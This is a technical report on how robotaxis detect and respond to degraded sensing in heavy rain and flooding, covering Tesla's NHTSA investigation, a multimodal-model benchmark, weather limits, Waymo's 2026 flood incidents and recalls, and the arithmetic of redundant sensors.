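One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks, run them on the same input and measure how much their outputs differ. Suppose five networks give the probability of a cyclist in a grey, smeared part of the image as 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is only 0.006. The networks could produce the same numbers for an empty road, so this measure may not reveal that the view is obscured.

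The detectors agree because they learned from similar examples, in which a smooth patch was nearly always background. Similarly, all five detectors in the NIST study missed the stop sign in the real-car test. Many systems also calculate uncertainty only for the boxes a detector reports, so a missed cyclist has no uncertainty value.

#### Detection of unfamiliar input

Another check compares the current input with the training data. In its simplest form, it takes one feature of the image, such as contrast, and calculates:

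distance = |x − μ| / σ

Here x is the feature's current value, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose contrast averages 40 in dry training images, with a standard deviation of 10. A rainy image with a contrast of 10 has a distance of 3, which sets off an alarm with a threshold of 2.5. Real systems apply the same principle to hundreds of features from inside the network.

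If engineers then add many rainy images to the training data, the mean might fall to 30 and the standard deviation rise to 15. The same image would then have a distance of 1.3, and the alarm would stay off. The extra data may have improved the detector, but it hasn't restored any detail that the rain removed. Because this check measures how familiar an image is, it can miss an unreadable image if the training data contains many similar ones.

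#### Looking for things that should be there

A car can partly solve the problem of the empty list by recording which space it has actually observed. If a laser pulse returns from a wall 60 metres away, the path to the wall was almost certainly clear. If no echo returns, the path could be clear or the echo could have been too weak to detect. The software can mark the space as free in the first case and unknown in the second, and the planner can slow the car before it enters unknown space.

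A robotaxi can run a similar test with a stored map. If the map has lamp posts at 30, 50 and 70 metres and the lidar detects only the nearest, something has reduced its range. But detecting a lamp post at 50 metres doesn't show that the car could detect a cyclist there, because the post may reflect more light. By the range equation, a post that reflects 40% of the light is detectable in dry air at twice the distance of a cyclist's jacket that reflects 10%.

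Both methods produce false alarms in wet conditions. Puddles stop the lidar from receiving echoes from the ground, so a harmless wet street can appear to contain large patches of unknown space. A car that braked for each patch would make little progress.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

NHTSA is investigating the check that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses to recognise when conditions are too bad to drive. FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, not a robotaxi. NHTSA (2025) treats it as Level 2, which means a person in the driver's seat has to supervise it continuously.

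In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, based on four reported crashes. According to Electrek (2026), it upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars.

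NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla reported more crashes in similar surroundings in its answers, and in each of these FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception software therefore missed a vehicle, and the check on that software also failed to give the driver a useful warning.

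Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA has concerns about both the original system and the updated one, and in March the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

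Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is not a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Most of the 3.2 million cars may also have spent little time in poor visibility with FSD on.

#### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

In July NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), lists glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions of concern, not rain. A footnote puts "general rain" among the conditions a car may be able to clear, in this case with its wipers. Wipers don't remove spray from the air or dry a cyclist's jacket, so the same check could plausibly fail in a downpour, though the nine crashes are not evidence that it has.

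Several of NHTSA's requests would be good questions for any robotaxi maker. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise a visibility problem after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For two versions of the detection software, it requests the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, along with the threshold used.

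In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. It asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone is not evidence of what the document contains.

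Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those for data on each crash, the design of the alerts and the changes to reduce false braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published in October 2026, lists the March upgrade but reports no outcome.

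A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its software has to act on the result of the degradation check. On the wet road in the earlier examples, a car travelling at 40 mph takes about five seconds to stop, including half a second to respond, so an alarm just before impact would come too late. NHTSA's investigation covers only the supervised versions of FSD. Tesla's robotaxis also rely on cameras, but they may not use the same degradation check.

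### Can multimodal models recognise what they cannot observe?

Some developers are building driving software from multimodal models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Such a model could in principle report from the sensor data that the lidar can no longer detect a cyclist. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can do this.

The researchers took about 1,300 test frames from K-Radar, the dataset of driving in real bad weather, and derived more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions from them. They gave the models the camera image and drew the lidar and radar data as overhead pictures. Some questions asked whether an object was fully, partly or not at all observable by a particular sensor. Others asked where the main risk was, what cautious action to take, or whether a proposed path was safe. The table gives the percentage of correct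 answers:

| Model | Observable by this sensor? | Where is the risk? | Cautious action | Is the path safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.5 | 68.3 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 34.2 | 60.1 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12.2 | 56.8 | 99.6 | 42.5 |
| ObsDrive-RL | 66.3 | 61.3 | 99.4 | 99.0 |

If each observability question offered only the three levels as answers, guessing would score about 33%. Qwen3VL-32B scored barely higher, and Alpamayo-1.5, a model built for driving, scored much lower. Gemini-3.1-Pro's lead over the other off-the-shelf models should be treated with some caution because the researchers had used it to refine the observability labels and the questions. People then checked the questions and corrected errors.

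The models nearly always chose the cautious action. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise that caution is needed but can't identify the specific risk. The models may instead be biased towards cautious answers. A robotaxi with that bias could pull over even in light rain, so a useful test also has to count unnecessary caution.

Yan and colleagues also report that bad weather clearly lowers the observability scores. Their figures support this for rain, where Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 56 to 52, but GPT-5 scored 54 in sleet and 40 in normal weather. The models seem generally poor at judging what a sensor can observe, and somewhat worse at it in rain.

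#### Training a model to do better

The researchers built their own model, ObsDrive-RL, by training Qwen2.5VL-7B on normal weather and then using reinforcement learning on bad weather, rewarding correct answers. Its observability score in rain rose from 39 to 65.

Most of that gain may depend on K-Radar and the style of its questions. On simulated rain from another benchmark, DriveBench, the trained model scored 41.5 for perception and the original scored 40.1. On real rainy scenes from a third dataset, using only camera images, the trained model scored 54.3 and the original scored 55.9. With lidar added, the trained model scored 64.1 and the original scored 62.9.

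Yan and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers don't show how a car would drive. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. On these results, though, multimodal models can't yet be relied on to detect when a robotaxi's sensors are no longer working well enough.

### Weather limits in the ODD

A maker can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in advance which weather the car may drive in. Words such as "moderate rain" need a number before software can apply them. The British specification PAS 1883, a forerunner of ISO 34503, gives these bands:

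| Rain | Rate |
|---|---|
| Light | Below 2.5 mm/h |
| Moderate | 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h |
| Heavy | 7.6 to 50 mm/h |
| Violent | 50 to 100 mm/h |
| Cloudburst | Above 100 mm/h |

If Tesla's undefined "moderate" rain followed these bands, its robotaxis would have to stop operating at 7.6 mm/h. The heavy band is so wide that, by the LISA formula, rain at the top of it weakens a lidar beam more than three times as much per kilometre as rain at the bottom. A maker that allows some heavy rain should therefore state a rainfall rate, not just the name of the band.

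Engineers can set the rain limit for driving by measuring how far away the car detects a cyclist at increasing rain rates. The limit is the rate at which that distance becomes too short for the permitted speed. They need to use the rain rate measured during the test rather than the test facility's setting.

#### Checking the rate on the road

Measuring a rain rate from a moving car is difficult. An ordinary rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much escapes through drops on the outside. This shows how wet the glass is, which depends on the wipers and the car's speed as well as the rain. Drops 2 millimetres across fall at about 6.5 metres per second, so a vertical sensor window on a car travelling at 50 km/h collects about twice as much water as the same area of road. In still air, a parked car's window collects almost none.

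A rain gauge measures the rainfall rate more directly, but slowly. A common type tips a small bucket after every 0.2 millimetres of rain, which at 16 mm/h means once every 45 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 625 metres in that time. Weather radar covers the whole city, but its readings are usually several minutes old and are taken high above the street. Lidar can also estimate the rate from changes in its echoes, although the experiment described earlier used a stationary sensor.

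A fleet can combine these sources, but it also has to allow for rain that is getting heavier. Suppose the limit is 16 mm/h, the rate is climbing by 3 mm/h every minute, and the car needs two minutes to find a place to stop. The car then has to start searching when the rate reaches 10 mm/h. Waiting to resume the trip until the rate falls to a lower level, perhaps 8 mm/h, would keep the car from stopping and starting each time the rain crossed the limit.

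A rain-rate limit can't replace checks on the sensors, because even a perfect rain-rate reading wouldn't include spray from a lorry or a drop on one lens. It is safer for the robotaxi to treat conditions as outside its operational design domain (ODD) when either the rain rate is too high or the measured detection range is too short.

### Slowing, pulling over or stopping in the lane

If the weather becomes too bad to drive in during a trip, the car still has to bring itself to a stop with sensors that the weather has degraded.

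Slowing down shortens the distance the car needs. With the earlier assumptions for a wet road, a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², the highest speed at which the car can stop within its detection range is:

| Detection range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 65 km/h |
| 35 m | 53 km/h |
| 25 m | 44 km/h |
| 15 m | 33 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h |

The table works only if the car estimates its detection range correctly. If it estimates 35 metres but can detect someone in a soaked jacket only at 25, it will drive too fast. Slowing down also raises the risk of being hit from behind. A driver following at 40 mph, with a response time of 1.5 seconds and the same braking, needs about 37 metres to avoid hitting a car moving at 20 km/h. In heavy rain the driver may not see the car from that far away, though hazard lights would help.

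Pulling over takes the car out of that driver's path, but it requires more perception than driving straight on. The car has to find a free space, check that no cyclist is coming up beside it and often cross a cycle lane. Its side and rear sensors may be as wet as the front ones. Water also tends to collect along the kerb, and on a fast road without a shoulder there may be nowhere to stop for several minutes.

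Stopping in the lane relies least on the sensors, because the car only has to brake. But the stopped car is an obstacle that other drivers may see late. The same following driver needs about 67 metres to stop behind a stationary car, almost twice the distance needed behind the slow one. Passengers who get out step into traffic. A fleet that stops this way can also block ambulances, as happened in San Francisco.

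Stopping in the lane makes sense when the car can no longer detect anything reliably, because driving any further risks hitting something. If it can still detect some things, driving slowly to the nearest safe stopping place is usually better. The easiest way to avoid the choice is to pause the service before the storm arrives, which depends on a good forecast.

### What the standards and rules require

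Under ISO 21448, the standard for systems that work as designed but not well enough, makers look for "triggering conditions", such as heavy spray that hides a cyclist from the lidar. They then have to reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level, for example with better sensors or a narrower operational design domain, and keep looking for unknown hazards after launch. The standard doesn't set an acceptable miss rate or a maximum rain rate.

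ISO 34502 describes how to test automated driving with scenarios. It separates disturbances of perception, such as rain on a sensor, from disturbances in traffic and in the control of the vehicle, such as a slippery road. That helps a tester find out whether a car failed because it missed a cyclist or because it braked too late. The standard's stated scope is limited-access highways, so it doesn't directly cover a robotaxi on city streets. ISO 34503 provides a common structure for writing down an ODD, including its weather, but following it doesn't ensure that the limits a maker chooses are safe.

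The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, makes some of this binding. The car has to recognise the limits of its ODD and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it can't continue within them. It should brake at no more than 4 m/s² where possible and stop in the safest place available, given the traffic and the road. It may move off again only after a self-check or a human operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone.

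UN Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping systems with a driver on board who can take over. It requires strategies for weather that shortens the sensors' range, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver. An empty robotaxi cannot hand control back. UN working groups have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

The United States has no federal rule on when a robotaxi must leave its ODD. NHTSA can investigate a defect and seek a recall, but Digital Trends points out that this approach reveals some risks only once the cars are on the road. California's deployment rules, first adopted in 2018, require makers to disclose conditions, such as fog or wet roads, in which the car can't operate reliably, and to describe how it reacts to them. Moving out of the traffic lanes is one suggested reaction.

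China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard sets performance requirements for responding to hazards and calls for confirmatory tests by outside organisations.

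## Robotaxis on flooded streets in 2026

Between April and November 2026, floodwater swept away one Waymo robotaxi and stranded several others. In the best-documented case, the car detected the water but still drove into it.

### San Antonio, 20 April

Waymo started service in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. In early April one of its cars got stuck in floodwater near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). On 20 April another Waymo drove onto a flooded road, and the current carried it into Salado Creek. The city's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). Both cars were empty, and nobody was hurt.

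Waymo initially told KSAT only that the car had entered a flooded road "during a period of intense rain". In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company disclosed that the car had detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and "proceeded at reduced speed".

By this account, the failure was one of response, not detection, because the car already had the water on record and kept going.

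Waymo gave no cause in the report and no detection distance. The software may have underestimated the depth, or the planner may have had no rule that made the car stop. If the car first detected the water 30 metres ahead, it would still have entered at about 44 km/h under full braking at the wet-road rate assumed earlier. However, Waymo describes the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop", which suggests that the car kept going because of a software decision more than a lack of room to stop.

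SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo overcompensated after its cars had stopped in traffic at small puddles. This is a guess based on an online video, but the trade-off between stopping for small puddles and driving into floodwater is real.

### The recall and its interim remedy

Recall 26E026 covers all 3,791 vehicles that can operate without a driver using Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation system. Waymo owns them all and can change their software and maps itself.

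Waymo applied an interim remedy to the whole fleet on 20 April, the day of the incident, and its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later. The remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the operational design domain (ODD), excluding conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo has not published the rules, but such a control might close a low-lying road to the route planner whenever forecast rainfall exceeds a set amount.

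The interim remedy therefore makes a car less likely to encounter floodwater, but the recall report describes no change to how the car responds if it does. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson called the problem an "area of improvement" specific to higher-speed roads and said the company provides over half a million trips a week. But SFist reports that cars in Austin also stalled after driving onto flooded streets, so the problem was not limited to San Antonio.

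### Estimating the depth of water

A robotaxi that stopped at every puddle would be useless in rain, so its software has to estimate which water is too deep to drive through. Suppose a car weighs 2,200 kg and has an underside of nine square metres, 15 cm above the road. Once the water reaches the underside, each further centimetre supports about 90 kg. In 30 cm of water, the tyres carry less than 40% of the car's weight, and at about 40 cm the car floats until water leaks in. A current can push the car sideways in water much too shallow to float it.

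Slowing down is sensible in a shallow puddle because it reduces spray and helps the tyres keep their grip. However, it does not reduce buoyancy, so a slow car can float away in deep water as easily as a fast one.

#### Lidar

Standing water often leaves a gap in a lidar scan. The gap can show where the water is, but not how deep it is.

Light from a lidar two metres above the road hits the water 20 metres ahead at a very shallow angle, and about half of it reflects off the surface. Clear water absorbs roughly half of the remaining infrared light every 10 cm. If the water is 30 cm deep, the light travels about 45 cm on its slanted way down and the same distance back, so only about one part in 500 of the light that enters the water is left, before counting further losses at the surface. Floodwater is usually muddy, which leaves even less. A car's lidar therefore can't measure the depth of a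 serious flood from a useful distance.

#### Cameras

A camera can pick up ripples, reflections and floating debris, which may reveal a current. It can also be used to estimate depth from objects of known size. If the lower half of a parked car's 70 cm tyres is underwater, the water there is about 35 cm deep. This method needs a suitable object and enough light. A lorry driving safely through the water is a poor guide to whether a robotaxi can, because the lorry is heavier and sits higher.

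#### Maps

A detailed map offers a more general method if it includes the height of the road surface. Still water is level, so the car can find the water's edge and look up the height of the road there:

depth = height of the road at the water's edge − lowest height of the road under the water

If the water's edge is at an elevation of 12.40 metres and the road dips to 12.05 metres, the water is 35 cm deep at the lowest point. On a road with a 2% slope, misplacing the edge by a metre along the road changes the depth estimate by only 2 cm.

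The calculation assumes that the road still has its mapped shape and that the water isn't moving. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) points out that shallow-looking water can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement and fast currents. A map made in dry weather includes none of these. Waymo's recall report doesn't describe how its software decides whether a car can drive through water, so outsiders can't tell if it uses this method.

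### Atlanta, 20 May

A month after the San Antonio incident, a sudden afternoon downpour and debris-clogged drains flooded parts of Atlanta. An empty Waymo got stuck, even though the interim remedy was already in place. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of the company's own triggers took effect.

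A dip in a road can flood within minutes. Suppose rain at 50 mm/h falls on two hectares of roofs and pavement that drain towards a flat dip of 500 square metres, and the drain is blocked. About 17 cubic metres of water reach the dip every minute, raising the level by 3.3 cm. After nine minutes the water is 30 cm deep. A forecaster would have to notice the storm and issue a warning in that time, and the fleet would then have to act on it.

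Alerts work better when a storm develops slowly or the forecast is good. On 25 December 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of an early-morning flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported. But warnings cover large areas, so they don't show which single block a clogged drain may flood. Map restrictions can also miss a flooded street, since debris can flood one that has never flooded before.

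A fleet can also generate its own alerts. The first car to detect deep water could mark the location for the others. This would be quicker than an official warning, but it wouldn't help the first car.

Waymo has explained why the car was out in the storm, but not why it entered the water instead of stopping short of it. Waymo has not said whether the car detected the water, so the car could have missed it, misjudged its depth or responded too weakly, as in San Antonio.

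The explanation also covers only one car. Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in another Waymo that day. According to AccuWeather, it drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. Even without an official warning, the first flooded road was a good reason to end her trip early.

### The pauses in the South

By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. AccuWeather attributes the pauses to the recent incidents and to forecasts of more heavy rain. Waymo said its cars can handle heavy rain but that it may pause service when the rain is intense or flash flooding is possible. Service had resumed in some of the six cities by the time AccuWeather reported this.

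Rides took much longer to return in San Antonio. Texas Public Radio had expected them in the week of 10 May, but Waymo resumed them only in September, after its cars had driven the streets for a few weeks without customers. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that weather alerts now respond faster to heavy rain and that new software improves the detection of floodwater and adjusts the car's route. CultureMap San Antonio also writes that Waymo pulled all 3,791 cars off the road after the Atlanta incident, but it probably confused this with the recall, because AccuWeather reported normal service in other cities at the time.

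Waymo opened its San Antonio service to everyone on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026). By then the company said it had fixed the problems, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

### San Francisco, 18 November

Five weeks later, a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on central San Francisco in a day, nearly as much as the city normally gets in all of November. At least five Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Mayor Daniel Lurie, cited in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

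The best-known car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers. It blocked one of the few passable lanes, and other drivers had to veer into deeper water to get around it, according to local reports quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The car seems to have detected and avoided the hazard, but it stopped in a bad place.

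A second car was disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. It may have driven into the water, as happened in San Antonio, or the water may have risen around it after it stopped.

A third car stopped on Fell Street with a passenger, Amy Gutierrez. She said her call went to three specialists in turn, and it took them half an hour to move the car to the right-hand lane. As of February, Waymo had a tool for moving stopped cars, but had used it only in training and intended it for fast roads. Either the company has since begun using it on city streets, or the specialists suggested a path and the car drove it by itself.

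Waymo said it had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. At around 10:20 am, a passenger posted a video of his stalled car. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 am and resumed it the next day.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reasonably takes the new incidents as a sign that the problem may be more complicated than it appears. The software changes for San Antonio may have contributed to them, since a car that detects water more readily will also stop more often, but Waymo has published nothing that confirms this.

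### Entering water or stopping in traffic

A robotaxi that enters deep water can be lost, along with anyone inside. One that stops in front of shallow water usually just delays traffic. The software can weigh the two errors by comparing their expected costs. If p is the probability that the water is impassable, stopping is the better choice when:

p > S / (E + S)

E is the cost of entering impassable water, and S is the cost of stopping for water the car could have crossed. The table gives the threshold for three assumed cost ratios.

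| Cost of entering, relative to stopping | Stop if the chance of impassable water is above |
|---|---|
| 50 times | 2% |
| 20 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 17% |

With a 50-to-1 ratio, "potentially untraversable" water on a 40 mph road would almost certainly justify a stop.

The harm from stopping, compared with driving into the water, depends on where the car is. A stopped car does little harm on a quiet street. On Oak Street it forced other drivers into deeper water, which was much more harmful, though driving into the water might still have been worse. During a flood, stopped cars can also block rescue vehicles, a risk that Axios raised after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

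Engineers can do more by making stops less disruptive than by adjusting the threshold. A car that detects water early enough can turn into a side street or pull over. One passenger in the November storm reported that his Waymo pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it encountered flooded streets. The trip was miserable, but the car apparently avoided both errors for most of it.

### The pause of 23 November

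The following week, after several days of talks with the city, Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service at 4 am on Monday, 23 November, before the bad weather arrived. Waymo cited forecasts of severe storms, public safety advisories and "historic King Tides", according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). King tides, the highest tides of the year, can flood low streets near the shore without any rain, so a limit based only on rain rate would not account for this danger.

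"Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times. The company gave no restart date but said service would return gradually as the weather improved.

An early pause prevents both errors, but it also takes cars off roads that may prove passable. By the time this one began, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, although the tides were still expected to be among the highest on record. The pause was probably less disruptive than usual because the mayor was already asking people to avoid unnecessary travel. But a company that paused for every such forecast would be a less dependable replacement for a private car or a bus.

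### Regulators, critics and rival fleets

NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2026) lists the final remedy as "currently under development", and there seems to be no later public filing that describes a finished one. Waymo may consider its September software update to be that remedy, but without a filing, outsiders can't check whether its cars now stop when they detect deep water on a fast road.

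It is also unclear whether NHTSA formally investigated the flooding. SFist, citing Bloomberg, reported on 13 May that federal regulators had opened an investigation, but neither of the agency's recall documents mentions one. The chronology in the recall report includes only Waymo's actions.

Later action against Waymo concerned other problems. On 17 November, the day before the San Francisco flood, news broke that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the company's cars from freeways after incidents that included driving into construction zones. Waymo then left freeways in every state. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's two recalls later that month covered 4,488 vehicles and were for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Leaving the freeways keeps Waymo's cars off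 some fast roads, but the San Antonio road had a limit of only 40 mph.

In May, the Texas blog Off the Kuff asked in *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents* who was checking Waymo's responses to the flooding. The post conceded that people also drive into floodwater, but argued that they have a strong incentive not to. The Atlanta storm submerged several ordinary cars too, but nobody has published a rate of flood incidents per mile for Waymo's cars or for human drivers, so it is unknown which enter floodwater more often.

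There is little basis for comparing Waymo with its rivals either. Tesla's plan for first responders excludes heavy rain and flooding, but its robotaxis reached San Antonio only on 9 November, long after the April storms. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in all of Texas in May, according to Texas Public Radio, and more than 1,500 in November. With so few cars on the road during the spring storms, a lack of flood incidents would be little evidence of how well Tesla's software handles water.

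## How sensor, software and network failures combine

A storm can degrade a robotaxi's sensors, flood its route and lengthen the wait for remote help within the same hour. Safety engineers call it a "common-cause failure" when one condition makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Such failures weaken a popular argument for using several kinds of sensor, which is that a camera, a lidar and a radar will rarely all miss the same cyclist.

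### Three sensors and one cyclist

Suppose each sensor has its own detector and the car brakes if any of them detects the cyclist in time. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Weather | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Radar misses | All three miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Heavy rain | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.009 |

The last column is the product of the other three. In clear weather the car misses one cyclist in 5,000, a much lower rate than any single sensor's. In heavy rain it misses about one in 110, or 45 times as many. The camera's miss rate rises only sixfold, the lidar's fivefold and the radar's by half, but these increases multiply (6 × 5 × 1.5 = 45).

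The calculation still assumes that the sensors fail independently in the rain. Now add a 2% chance of a shared cause that defeats all three at once:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.009 = 0.029

The car now misses one cyclist in 35, and the shared cause accounts for more than two-thirds of those misses. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would reduce total misses by about a third, compared with only about 15% from halving the radar's miss rate.

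#### Averages that mix the weather

A company might instead measure each sensor's miss rate over a whole year and multiply the averages. If it rains heavily 5% of the time, the averages are 0.0625 for the camera, 0.048 for the lidar and 0.1025 for the radar. Their product is 0.00031. The correct method multiplies within each kind of weather first and then averages, here without the shared cause:

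0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.009 = 0.00064

The true figure is twice the estimate, even though the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather. Over the year their failures are correlated, because the camera and the lidar do badly in the same hours. About 70% of the misses fall in the 5% of the time with heavy rain, so a test programme that drives mostly in sunshine would record few of them.

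### Requiring two sensors to agree

Letting any one sensor trigger the brakes is the most favourable rule for avoiding misses, but it also makes every sensor's false alarms count. Many safety designs therefore use a two-of-three vote, in which the car reacts only if at least two sensors report the object. With miss probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, an independent vote fails with probability:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

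The table applies both rules to the same imaginary sensors. It also assumes that each sensor falsely detects a cyclist on 1% of road stretches in clear weather and 5% in heavy rain, and that these errors are again independent.

| Rule | Misses, clear | Misses, heavy rain | False alarms, clear | False alarms, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 0.02% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 1.1% | 11.7% | 0.03% | 0.7% |

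Passengers would not tolerate a car that braked for nothing on one stretch of road in seven. But in heavy rain the sensors' vote misses more than 11% of cyclists, which is hardly better than the 15% the radar misses on its own.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, work through such a vote with much better sensors. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their example, three sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 encounters. After allowing for the small sample, they estimate the miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, and the formula gives a failure probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters as in the example.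 Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their validation process has a separate step for dependent performance.

Voting also has a practical drawback, because detectors that work differently often differ on details that don't matter, such as the exact edge of a parked van. According to *The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on architectures for automated driving, such differences can switch the car to its fallback channel and stop it needlessly. One proposed alternative lets the planner use only the space that both perception channels mark as free. A cyclist detected by either channel then blocks the path, which brings back the any-one-sensor rule and its false alarms.

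### Mobileye's case for separate systems

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has based much of its safety case on multiplying the miss rates of separate sensing systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of one accident-causing error per billion hours in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Showing directly that a system meets this target would take more than a billion hours of driving, or about what 3.3 million cars do in a year.

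Their solution was to build three subsystems, engineered independently and based on different technologies, and take a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They didn't require perfect independence. For any two subsystems they assumed only that:

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(first misses) × P(second misses)

Here c is a constant, and c = 1 covers full independence. A majority vote among three subsystems fails only if at least two of them fail together. There are three possible pairs, so if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for false alarms, or "ghosts", so the combined probability of a miss or a false alarm is at most 6cp². If c is small, each subsystem needs an error rate of only about one in 100,000, which engineers can test on roughly 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

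Mobileye's current design uses two subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each must detect everything and build its own complete model of the surroundings, and the company has built a development car that can drive using either one alone. Mobileye calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' miss rates. It claims that this reduces the driving data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* adds that later updates to each subsystem also need less validation data.

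With the invented rain figures, the camera subsystem would miss 30% of cyclists and the radar-lidar subsystem 3%, if detection by either radar or lidar is enough. The product is 0.009 again, because grouping independent sensors doesn't change it. Two subsystems can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, and the product applies only if the car acts on a warning from either one. If both had to agree, the car would miss 32% of cyclists in heavy rain.

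Separate systems have advantages that don't depend on this arithmetic. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, argues that a car with separate subsystems can keep driving safely if one fails, whereas a car that fuses its sensors early would have to stop immediately. Unlike a network that merges raw data, separate subsystems also produce separate lists of objects, so engineers can count how often one subsystem misses something the other detected.

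#### Does heavy rain break the assumption?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that heavy rain affects both cameras and lidar, but argue that it causes different kinds of errors. A camera might miss an object, while lidar might detect drops in the air as an object. These errors don't produce a majority vote for the same wrong result.

Rain makes lidar detect objects that aren't there, but it also shortens lidar's range, especially for a soaked dark jacket, and lidar misses any object beyond that range. Heavy rain therefore raises the miss rates of both sensors at once.

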